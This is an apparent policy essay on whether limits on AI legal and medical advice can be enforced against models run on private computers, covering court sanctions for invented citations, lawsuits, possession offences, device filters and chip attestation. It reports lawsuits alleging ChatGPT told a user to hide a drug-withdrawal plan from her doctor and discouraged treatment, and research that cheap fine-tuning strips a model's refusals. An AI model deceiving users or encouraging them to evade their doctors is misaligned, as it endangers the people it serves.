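*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating the large companies leading AI development rather than models or their uses. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A regulator could then examine the company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as its models.

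They object that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models because so many people use AI. Their example is a Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

This is a good objection to making users file paperwork in advance, but Howard's basic proposal and Perault's are mostly about liability afterwards. A law against fraud puts no burden on an honest business that uses AI to write a job advertisement.

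Another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections, that some risks of advanced AI fall on the users themselves, also applies to liability. If an AI system defrauds or blackmails its own user, they argue, a rule on how people use AI makes little sense. They have future systems in mind, but a person who follows bad medical advice from a private model is in much the same position. Their own proposal would not help that person much, because it is aimed at grave new risks from the largest developers and isn't meant to settle what AI may say about an eviction notice. It would also not cover a volunteer who spends a few dollars altering a small model.

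### A brief with invented cases

Suppose a landlord's lawyer drafts a brief using a model on his own computer and files it without checking the citations. The model has invented six cases. The court can read the brief even though it cannot see what he does on his computer. The opposing lawyer cannot find the cases, and the judge orders the landlord's lawyer to explain.

A judge does not have to find out whether a lawyer used AI, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it under Rule 11 in federal courts and similar rules in state courts. The Nebraska Supreme Court applied this principle on 4 December 2026 in *State v. Smith*, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). A lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases in a criminal appeal and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court never established where the citations came from, but it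 struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In Britain, a separate tracker kept by a barrister had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

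Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down Charlotin's American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492 entries, 587 involved lawyers, and in 466 of those the AI tool is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". So in about four-fifths of the cases involving lawyers, the record does not show whether the lawyer used ChatGPT, a specialist legal product or a private model, but the courts still dealt with the false citations.

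Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyer entries and a monetary penalty in 158, with a median of $3,000. The cases below come from Charlotin, Vaquill and Newsroom America.

| Case | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | $5,000, and letters to the judges named on the fake opinions |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest stayed |
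| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204, the largest sum in the American lawyer entries |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
| *State v. Smith* (Nebraska, 2026) | Citations and arguments struck out; referral for discipline |

Lawyers who mislead the court about fake citations tend to fare worse. In *Mata*, the lawyers stood by the fake cases and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court in *Fletcher* said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if counsel had been more forthcoming. A private model could make such lies safer for the lawyer, because the only logs would be on the lawyer's own disk, but the court could still find that the cases do not exist.

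Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions on a lawyer, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

The deterrence sum is therefore very different from the tenant's ten cents. Suppose that the judge or the opposing lawyer looks up each of the six invented cases with a probability of one third, independently of the others. The chance that at least one check exposes the lawyer is 1 − (2/3)^6, or about 91%. About 27% of the lawyer entries record a sum of money, so with the median of $3,000 the expected payment is roughly

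0.91 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $740.

The one-third figure is invented, and the result leaves out suspension, lost clients and a malpractice suit from the landlord. Even without these, it probably exceeds the cost of an hour checking six citations. The lawyer can avoid the penalty by checking them, and may keep using the private model.

It is harder to tell whether sanctions have changed lawyers' behaviour. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, though some recent decisions may not have reached his list yet. Lawyers still need to check what the better tools produce. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering.

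### Selling a private model's medical advice

Suppose a man with no medical licence advertises "second opinions" for $40. He types each client's symptoms into a model on his own computer and reads them the answer over the phone. One client asks whether she can stop taking a blood thinner. The model's answer is yes, and he tells her so. She stops taking it and has a stroke.

The state can prosecute him without his computer, though it may contain the best evidence of what the model told him. Prosecutors can use his advertisement, the client's payment and her account of the call. An investigator can also pose as a client, as Pennsylvania's did with the character Emilie. Practising medicine without a licence is an offence in every state, and it is no defence that the advice came from software. The client could also sue him for negligence, though a man who charges $40 a call may have little money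 and no insurance.

Enforcement is less certain against an unqualified health adviser than against the lawyer, because nobody routinely checks the adviser's work. Clients who get good advice have no reason to complain, and some who get bad advice will never connect it with the harm they suffer. This is also true of quacks who don't use AI, but a private model could make quackery more common by letting people who know no pharmacology talk fluently about drug interactions.

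### When the user is the victim

Regulating use does much less to protect a tenant who asks for advice on her own case. Suppose her private model tells her that she can ignore the court papers, so she misses the hearing and the landlord wins by default. Nobody else saw the advice, and there is nobody to punish because she has deceived nobody and sold nothing.

People who represent themselves already suffer from such mistakes, and account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count (59%). Willison quotes an analysis for Stanford by Riana Pfefferkorn, who called it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools had "betrayed" so many people who could not afford a lawyer. Courts have to protect themselves and the other side from false citations, so they may penalize the victim of the bad advice. In a 2023 case on Charlotin's list, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man without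 a lawyer and made him pay the other side's fees and costs.

When the advice comes from a hosted service, there is at least a company to sue. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), a report on the Israeli news site Ynet (גואטה, 2026), describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. The parents say she died after following ChatGPT's plan for coming off her epilepsy drug, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

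A Florida man makes a similar claim in a suit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, and he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI may win. But if the engineer had used a private model, her parents would have had no provider to sue and would have had to sue whoever published the weights.

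### Whether the developer of free weights is liable

A malpractice claim against the developer of an open model would probably fail. Such a claim requires "some kind of a contract" to give advice, according to Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). He was explaining why OpenAI's terms make malpractice claims over ChatGPT hard to bring. A developer that posts a model for anyone to download has even less of a relationship with its users.

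Product liability is more promising because the injured person doesn't need a contract with the maker. In the United States, it is mainly state law. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, generally applies to businesses that sell or commercially distribute a defective product. A hobbyist who shares altered weights probably isn't such a business, but a company that gives weights away to promote its paid services might be, since a free sample can also be a product. Disclaimers in open licences often fail against claims for physical injury.

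Courts have not settled whether a file of weights is a product, or whether a wrong answer is a defect in it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product-liability claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That ruling helps someone who says a company designed an app to keep a child talking. It helps much less when a bare set of weights produced an answer with a wrong dose, especially if somebody had altered the weights after release. The tenant would face a further obstacle, because strict product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses.

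The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". It still covers software that a business supplies free of charge as part of its commercial activity. A volunteer's model is therefore probably exempt, but it is less clear whether a model from OpenAI or Moonshot would be. A model whose licence restricts its use may not count as free and open-source. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, a person injured by the product can claim against the company but not against the volunteer.

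Two other limits matter more for advice. Compensation under the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so the tenant could not claim for losing her lease. The preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled that printing bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic reaction. A developer would surely compare its model's answers to the column. The injured user would reply that the software that produced the answer was defective.

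The new directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the current versions of gpt-oss and Kimi K3.

### The comparison with books

Defenders of the use-based approach can accept that there may be no one to hold liable and argue that this is how a free society treats adults. Anyone can buy a medical textbook, misread it and take the wrong dose. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, says people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their mother, mechanic or doctor.

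American courts have protected such books even when the information was poor or the author had no licence. In 1967 a New York court convicted Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, over a best-selling guide to estate planning, but a higher court overturned the conviction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to choose wild mushrooms to eat. If private models are like books, people injured by relying on their output may also have to bear the cost themselves.

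The comparison with a book is weakest when a model advises someone on her own problem, which is also when it is most useful. The opinion that prevailed in Dacey's case stressed that his book offered general advice to the public and did not address a particular person's problem. The tenant's model does address her problem, which is why she prefers it to a book. A book's errors are also the same in every copy, so a reviewer can find them and warn everyone, but the tenant may be the only person who ever sees the model's mistake. A model can also wrongly reassure a user who reports that her seizures have started, which a book on epilepsy cannot do.

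Still, nobody is posing as an expert to the tenant or taking her money. A rule against her private use would have to be justified as protecting her from her own judgment, and that is hard to justify when she is a competent adult who wants to know whether she must move out.

The case for limiting what a model may say is much easier to make when the user is 14, suicidal or having a psychotic episode. The argument from books depends on the reader being able to weigh what she reads and decide whether to act on it. A child may not be able to do this, and a person in crisis may have temporarily lost the ability. Buytaert's comparison with bars shows why these users are hard to protect. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and stop serving him, but no one can step in like this when a girl talks to a model alone in her bedroom. If she kills herself, a law that applies only after harm occurs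 has come too late, and her parents may have nobody to sue.

Defenders can reply that protecting children does not justify restricting everyone. The US Supreme Court took this view of books in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), when it struck down a law against selling adults books that were unsuitable for children. Defenders can add that parents are often able to control what is on a child's computer. This is a fair answer for a nine-year-old who uses the family computer, but it works less well for a teenager who knows more about computers than her parents do, and it does not address adults in crisis who live alone.

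## Possession offences and controls built into devices

Laws on harmful use do little to protect a teenager alone with a private model, or an adult in crisis who lives alone. To protect them before any harm occurs, a state would have to regulate the computer itself. It could make it a crime to keep certain material or software there, or require manufacturers to build limits into the machine. Criminal law already covers sexual images of children stored on private computers, and many copiers are built not to copy banknotes, but neither precedent is easy to apply to legal advice.

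### What British law forbids people to keep

In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, whether a camera or a model produced them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers anything that looks like a photograph, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers other images, such as drawings. Neither act has a general exception for someone who makes an image at home and shows it to nobody.

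The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that, before the Act, offenders were adapting ordinary AI models to produce child sexual abuse (CSA) images and selling the results, and that the adapted models were legal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) therefore makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", defined as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

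A person has a defence if somebody sent them the generator without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no cause to suspect what it was. The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the software to do. It does not cover a general image model that could produce abuse images but that nobody has adapted for the purpose, and the factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) compare English and American law on sexual abuse imagery in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They point out that there is no settled technical test for whether a model is specialised for producing abuse images. They also consider whether prosecutors could avoid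 that question by treating the weights themselves as images, since official guidance in both countries treats data that a computer can convert into an image as an image. But weights do not hold a one-to-one copy of a particular picture, as a compressed image file does.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the image-generator offence as not yet in force.

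Parliament was more cautious about "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes an offence that covers making and supplying these tools but not possessing them. Parliament has gone further on adult pornography. Possessing certain pornographic images of strangulation or simulated incest became a crime on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

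### How cases come to light

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks abuse images online, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its figures cannot include images that never leave the computer where they were made. Some developers of open-weight models ask for contact details before a download, but Mai and colleagues point out that this may show who has the model and not how they use it.

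Police investigations usually start with material that has left the suspect's computer. In October 2023 Meta reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices under a warrant. They allege that he had run the image model on his own laptop, where its use left no trail for them to follow, so the investigation began with the Instagram message.

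Storage companies are another source of tips. *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes Microsoft's and Google's use of "hash matching". Software reduces each file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. In a case summarised in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), the tip came from Dropbox, which had found the files on its servers.

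The British factsheet describes a similar check at the border. The police keep a database of millions of known abuse images, and a scan can check a phone or laptop for them in about 15 seconds. The new Act lets officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect the traveller of carrying such images. In trials with people who consented, officers examined 44 devices and got useful intelligence from 70% of them, a third of it relevant to child protection. However, the scan finds only images already in the database, so it would miss newly generated ones.

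Some developers put a watermark in the images their models generate. Mai and colleagues suggest that investigators could use it to tell whether a suspect made an image found on a seized computer or merely downloaded it. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions on whether retraining a model removes its watermark.

None of these methods finds a careful person who makes images at home, never shares them and never gives the police another reason to take the computer. Possession offences are still useful, partly because many offenders do share images. Long prison sentences also partly make up for the low risk of detection. If an offender had a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of being caught and serving five years, the expected penalty would be nearly two days in prison, not counting the loss of a job or family, compared with ten cents for the tenant who asks about her eviction.

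### American limits on punishing private possession

American law is narrower, mainly because of the First Amendment. Courts treat obscenity as unprotected speech, defining it roughly as material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and has no serious value. But even when the government can ban material from shops, it cannot always ban people from keeping it at home.

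| Material a person keeps at home | Can the government punish possession? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene material in general | No | *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) |
| Sexual images of real children | Yes | *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) |
| Sexual images with no real child that are not obscene | No | *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) |
| Obscene images with no real child | No, in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin | *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) |

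In *Stanley*, police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. Georgia argued that it could protect his mind from their effects. The Supreme Court replied that the state may not control what people read or watch alone at home.

*Osborne* concerned four photographs of real adolescents. Ohio aimed to destroy the market for such pictures to protect the children in them, which the Court distinguished from a "paternalistic interest" in regulating the owner's mind. Congress later extended the federal ban to realistic images that involved no real child, but the Court held in *Free Speech Coalition* that this reason did not apply to them. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers only obscene images and does not require that the child exist.

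Anderegg is accused under the 2003 law. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them at home. They concede that no real child appears in the images. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and a federal appeals court agreed on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote that *Stanley* protects the place where a person keeps obscene material, whatever the material depicts.

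The government argued that offenders could use AI images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that investigators can no longer tell AI images from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in 2002, and lower courts have to follow that decision. The decision left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and the abuse of children, but according to Lee, the government mostly repeated its old brief.

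The law may change. Lee and one of the other two judges wrote separately that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court because AI images are now nearly indistinguishable from photographs. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Court to clarify the law.

For now, this protection is limited. The other three charges against Anderegg remain, and the appeals court did not decide whether someone who makes and keeps an obscene image at home can be punished for making it. Receiving one is also a crime. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a different appeals court rejected a First Amendment defence from a man convicted of receiving obscene drawings of fictional children. Anyone who has such an image must have either made or received it, so a right to possess it may seldom keep a person out of prison. The protection also does not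 cover many of the AI cases that reach court. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that most of the federal cases its author had seen involved altered pictures of real children.

Federal law has no counterpart to the British offence for software, but Mai and colleagues found that some states have one. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed to produce abuse images, and Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing them. Nobody appears to have tested in an appeals court whether *Stanley* protects a program as it does a film.

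### Whether such offences could cover advice

British law already punishes people for possessing some kinds of information. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to have any item containing guidance on how to sexually abuse children. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to keep, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. These laws apply to a document on a private computer whether a person or a model wrote it, so a state could probably use a similar offence against instructions for a biological weapon.

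Eviction advice is different because it endangers no one else and is lawful almost everywhere. If the tenant's model told her that her landlord needs a court order, police who found the reply on her disk could find the same sentence on a court's website. Convicting her would require proving that a machine had applied the law to her particular case and persuading a jury that she deserved punishment for reading the result. In England, anyone, including her neighbour, may give legal advice outside a short list of reserved activities, such as conducting litigation, and a few regulated fields, such as immigration.

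In the United States, *Stanley* would be a serious obstacle. The state cannot punish someone for keeping obscene films at home, even though obscenity is unprotected speech, so it would be odd if it could punish a tenant for keeping an accurate account of her rights. *Osborne* would not help the state, because a ban on private advice protects the reader herself, and that is the paternalistic interest the Court contrasted with Ohio's. The state could reply that it was regulating how a machine operates and not what she reads. A court might accept this for a model that controls a car or a drug pump, but the argument is weaker for a model that only produces text.

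An offence of possessing the software would also be hard to define. The British offence can exclude general models because it is aimed at people who adapt them. But hardly anyone needs to adapt a model to get legal advice, because unaltered models already give it. An offence limited to specially adapted models would therefore miss most of the targeted use, while one covering every capable model would criminalise people who use them for tasks such as writing cover letters.

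### Right-to-compute laws

At least one state, Montana, has legislated in the opposite direction. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, limits state and local restrictions on the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. A restriction that infringes people's rights to property or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's definition is broad enough to include a home computer and the model on it. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

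The Act would clearly help someone whose town banned powerful graphics cards. Its effect on output rules is less certain because of the word "lawful". If Montana made it illegal to get medical advice from a private model, the state could argue that the user no longer had a lawful purpose. Read that way, the Act would not protect users from any ban the legislature passed. A court might avoid this result by asking whether the purpose would be lawful without the ban. A woman who wanted to understand her blood test would then have a good case.

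Montana's list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content. These are mostly harms to others, which suggests that the Act's drafters did not regard private reading as a problem. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. It does not bind Congress, and it does not protect someone who uses a computer to make illegal images.

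### Age signals from operating systems

California has chosen a modest control that works through operating systems such as Windows and Android. Its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) became law in October 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth. It then sorts the user into one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. An app must request the user's age group when the user downloads and opens the app, and the law treats the app's developer as knowing it from then on. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional.

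An age signal from the device could be useful for apps that run a model on the phone, because it does not require a company's server. The seller of an offline companion app could switch off romantic role-play for a 14-year-old without seeing her conversations. New York's law on children and chatbots depends on the user's age, which is otherwise very hard to determine offline.

The signal only reports an age group, however, so it doesn't help adults in crisis, and it helps minors only if the app acts on it. A free program for running downloaded models might count as an app under the Act, but the Act would be hard to enforce against a developer who was a volunteer abroad. The Act also relies on the age people enter. A parent who sets up a nine-year-old's tablet will probably enter the right age, but a 16-year-old who installs a free operating system on an old laptop can say he is an adult or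 remove the question.

### Banknotes, gun parts and advice

Banknote detection is the best precedent for a device that overrides its owner's instructions. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, called the EURion constellation, that colour copiers can recognise. A group of central banks also supplies makers of image software with a module that detects banknotes, apparently by a different, hidden mark. Adobe built the module into Photoshop more than twenty years ago, and the program will not open pictures of many notes.

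The filter's power has little to do with why this works well. The central banks design the notes, so they can print the mark that the machines detect. Every genuine note of a given type carries the same mark, which means the same thing whoever owns the copier. Few people need a perfect copy of a €50 note, and occasionally refusing a harmless picture does little harm.

Gun parts are harder to recognise because they carry no mark designed to help a machine detect them. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed requiring 3D printers sold in New York to contain technology that blocks the printing of guns, and legislators in Washington State and California introduced similar bills. A printer could compare each design with a library of known gun parts, or use a classifier to judge the shape. A library misses new designs. A classifier can catch some of them, but many gun parts look like ordinary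 tubes, springs and brackets, so it will also block some harmless parts, such as those for repairing a vacuum cleaner.

Legal advice has no fixed form that a filter could detect. The filter would have to distinguish "A landlord in New York generally needs a court order", which is general information, from "Your landlord needs a court order, so you can stay", which may be advice. The difference is whether the reply applies the law to the user's case, and a model can do that without using the word "you". The filter would also need to know which state the user was in, whether a licensed lawyer was supervising the reply, and whether the user wanted the words as dialogue for a play about an eviction.

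Even a good filter would make many mistakes, because most questions are lawful. Suppose that 50 out of every 10,000 questions to private models seek forbidden advice. Suppose too that a filter stops 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. It would block about 48 forbidden questions and

9,950 × 0.02 = 199

lawful ones, so about four out of five blocked questions would be lawful. These rates are invented, and a better filter would do less harm. But a company that runs a hosted service can study such mistakes and correct them the same day. A filter on a disconnected computer keeps making them until somebody updates it.

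Neither the banknote filter nor an advice filter can bind someone who controls the software. GIMP, a free image editor whose code anyone can change, does not include the central banks' module. Many 3D printers also run software that their owners can replace. Programs for running models are often open-source too, and if a law required them to contain an advice filter, somebody would soon publish a version without it. A filter can still be useful on a device such as a copier, because most owners never change its software. But people who run private models have already gone to the trouble of installing one, so downloading an unfiltered version is a small extra step.

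### Controls in chips

Gomes argues that governance should act where models run, through controls in the hardware, because software is so easy to alter. He cites research in which training on ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the refusals of a model on OpenAI's own service. Restricting open-weight models would not fix this weakness. EU guidance would not fix it either, because it makes people who modify a model responsible as providers only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing power to qualify.

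His main tool is attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts a task, it hashes the software and signs the hash with the key. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of approved software. If the signature is valid and the hash is on the list, the checker can release whatever the task needs, such as the key to a set of encrypted weights. Changing the software changes the hash, so an altered copy fails the check.

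Nvidia already sells data-centre chips that can attest to their state, mainly so that customers can trust a rented server. Gomes also draws on FlexHEG, a research-stage proposal for secure hardware attached to AI chips to enforce flexible guarantees. He would have chips log training runs and limit the computing power available to tasks that do not attest. His scheme combines hardware with software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, and he does not think any of them is enough alone.

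The case is strongest for large operations. Somebody who secretly runs a huge model for thousands of customers needs many advanced chips, and few companies make them. A limit on computing power would not catch the tenant. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about

500 × 16 billion = 8 trillion operations.

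A good gaming card can perform some 30 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it could do the arithmetic for the reply in less than a third of a second. The reply takes longer in practice because the card spends most of its time moving weights in and out of memory. A limit low enough to stop her would also stop any modern video game. Gomes's own evidence raises the same difficulty for retraining, since the alterations he worries about most are among those that need the least computation.

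The state could instead require home computers to run only approved software, as a games console does. That would reach the tenant, but it would also stop a student from running a program she had written without somebody's permission. The requirement would take years to have much effect, because computers already in use have no such lock. Gomes names old hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties as problems that his approach has to solve. Even if these were solved, attestation would prove only that a computer was running an approved model, not whether the model's reply was legal advice.

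Ansari's taxonomy is less ambitious about home computers. Fifteen of its twenty controls on running models are rated as having a commercial basis, which means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that it would be good enough for a regulator. The ratings involve some judgment. A second person rated seven of the twenty controls, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

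His analysis of who might defeat the controls suggests why these ratings leave out private computers. It distinguishes the developer, the company that runs the model, the user and anyone who retrains it. Retraining removes controls inside the model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive because the company running it is separate from whoever retrains the model and has its own reasons to comply. On a private computer, the tenant runs the model, uses it and can retrain it, so there is no separate platform to hold the remaining controls.

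### The cost to privacy

The British border scan shows that a search can be fairly limited. It checks only for known images, does not copy the rest of the phone and alerts the officer without displaying what it found. A traveller who cooperates and has none of those images reveals almost nothing. If he refuses without a reasonable excuse, officers can arrest him and seize the device for a full forensic download.

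People have nevertheless objected strongly to permanent scanning of this kind on their own devices. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on iPhones against a list of known abuse images before they went to its online storage. Security researchers warned that governments could press the company to add other material to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A search for fixed images of serious crimes is about as favourable a case as device scanning can have.

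An advice filter would be more intrusive because it would have to read every conversation to find the forbidden ones. Many people may choose a private model so that they can ask about a divorce, an abortion or a drinking problem without anyone else knowing. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. The effect on privacy also depends on where the results go. A filter that blocks a reply and keeps no record mainly deprives the user of the answer. If the filter also reported users to the state from their own computers, four out of five reports would concern lawful questions, given the invented error rates above.

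Compulsory reporting would face constitutional problems in the United States too. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so courts generally allow a company to look through files on its own service and report what it finds. In the Dropbox case, the defendant argued that the company's search counted as a government search because Dropbox cooperated with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which the courts have treated as a government body. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender, the court was sceptical. That argument would be much stronger if a statute required every computer to search its owner's conversations and report them.

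A control is less intrusive when the person responsible for the computer chooses it. A mother can put a filter on her son's laptop without giving the state access to anyone else's. The makers of programs that run private models could also include a feature that recognises talk of suicide and shows a crisis line number, without blocking the reply or telling anyone. An adult who lives alone could turn the feature off, but he would have little reason to before he needed it.

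## How well models on private computers give the advice in question

The last premise of the argument that the limits are unenforceable is that private models are good enough for their answers to matter. The first limit on how good the tenant's model can be is her computer's memory.

### What fits on a home computer

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer has to keep them all in fast memory. In bytes, they take up

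parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory. Few laptops have that much, and no ordinary gaming graphics card does.

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model needs only 13.5 GB. A 4-bit number can take just 16 values, so the software stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, which stretches the 16 values over the range the group needs. The rounding usually makes a model slightly worse, but a large rounded model tends to perform better than a small unrounded one. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, recommend 4-bit compression over choosing a smaller model at higher precision. Rounding to much less than 4 bits makes a model much worse.

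The model also needs working memory, mainly for a cache that holds the conversation so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, calculated the memory needed to run a 27-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. The weights take about 14.6 GB, including scaling factors, a cache for 8,000 tokens takes 7.1 GB, and other overhead takes 2.1 GB. The total is 23.8 GB, which barely fits. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, and by the same assumptions the cache alone would need 16 GB. Various techniques reduce this, but a long conversation can still need more memory than the card has, even when the weights fit comfortably.

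| Computer | Memory | A model that fits | Its weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | Often 8 to 12 GB, shared with other apps | Qwen3 4B | 2 GB |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB, shared | Gemma 4 12B | 6 GB |
| Top gaming card | 24 or 32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB |
| Workstation or high-end Mac | 128 GB | gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB |

*Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google made the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory and no special AI hardware. Google also offers smaller versions for phones. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

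An ordinary laptop or phone costs the tenant nothing extra if she already owns it. In August 2025 Epoch AI put the price of a top gaming card, the 32 GB RTX 5090, at under $2,500. Memory chips became much more expensive over the following winter, so the card may well cost more now. She would also need a computer to put it in.

The largest open-weight models are far too large for any of these machines. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and needs about 377 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which would fill the memory of twelve RTX 5090s. Even at the 2025 price, the cards alone would cost nearly $30,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, needs about 850 GB. Kimi K3 is larger still, and rounding its parameters further would not shrink it much, because its published files already use only about four and a half bits per parameter.

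Home computers can run larger models when these use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. gpt-oss-120b works this way, so it runs faster than its size suggests, although the computer still has to store all of it. *AI Goes Off the Grid* describes how software can keep part of such a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's, though the model then runs more slowly. A patient hobbyist can therefore run a bigger model than the table implies, but most people would give up on a chatbot that took ten minutes to reply.

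### How far the best home models lag behind

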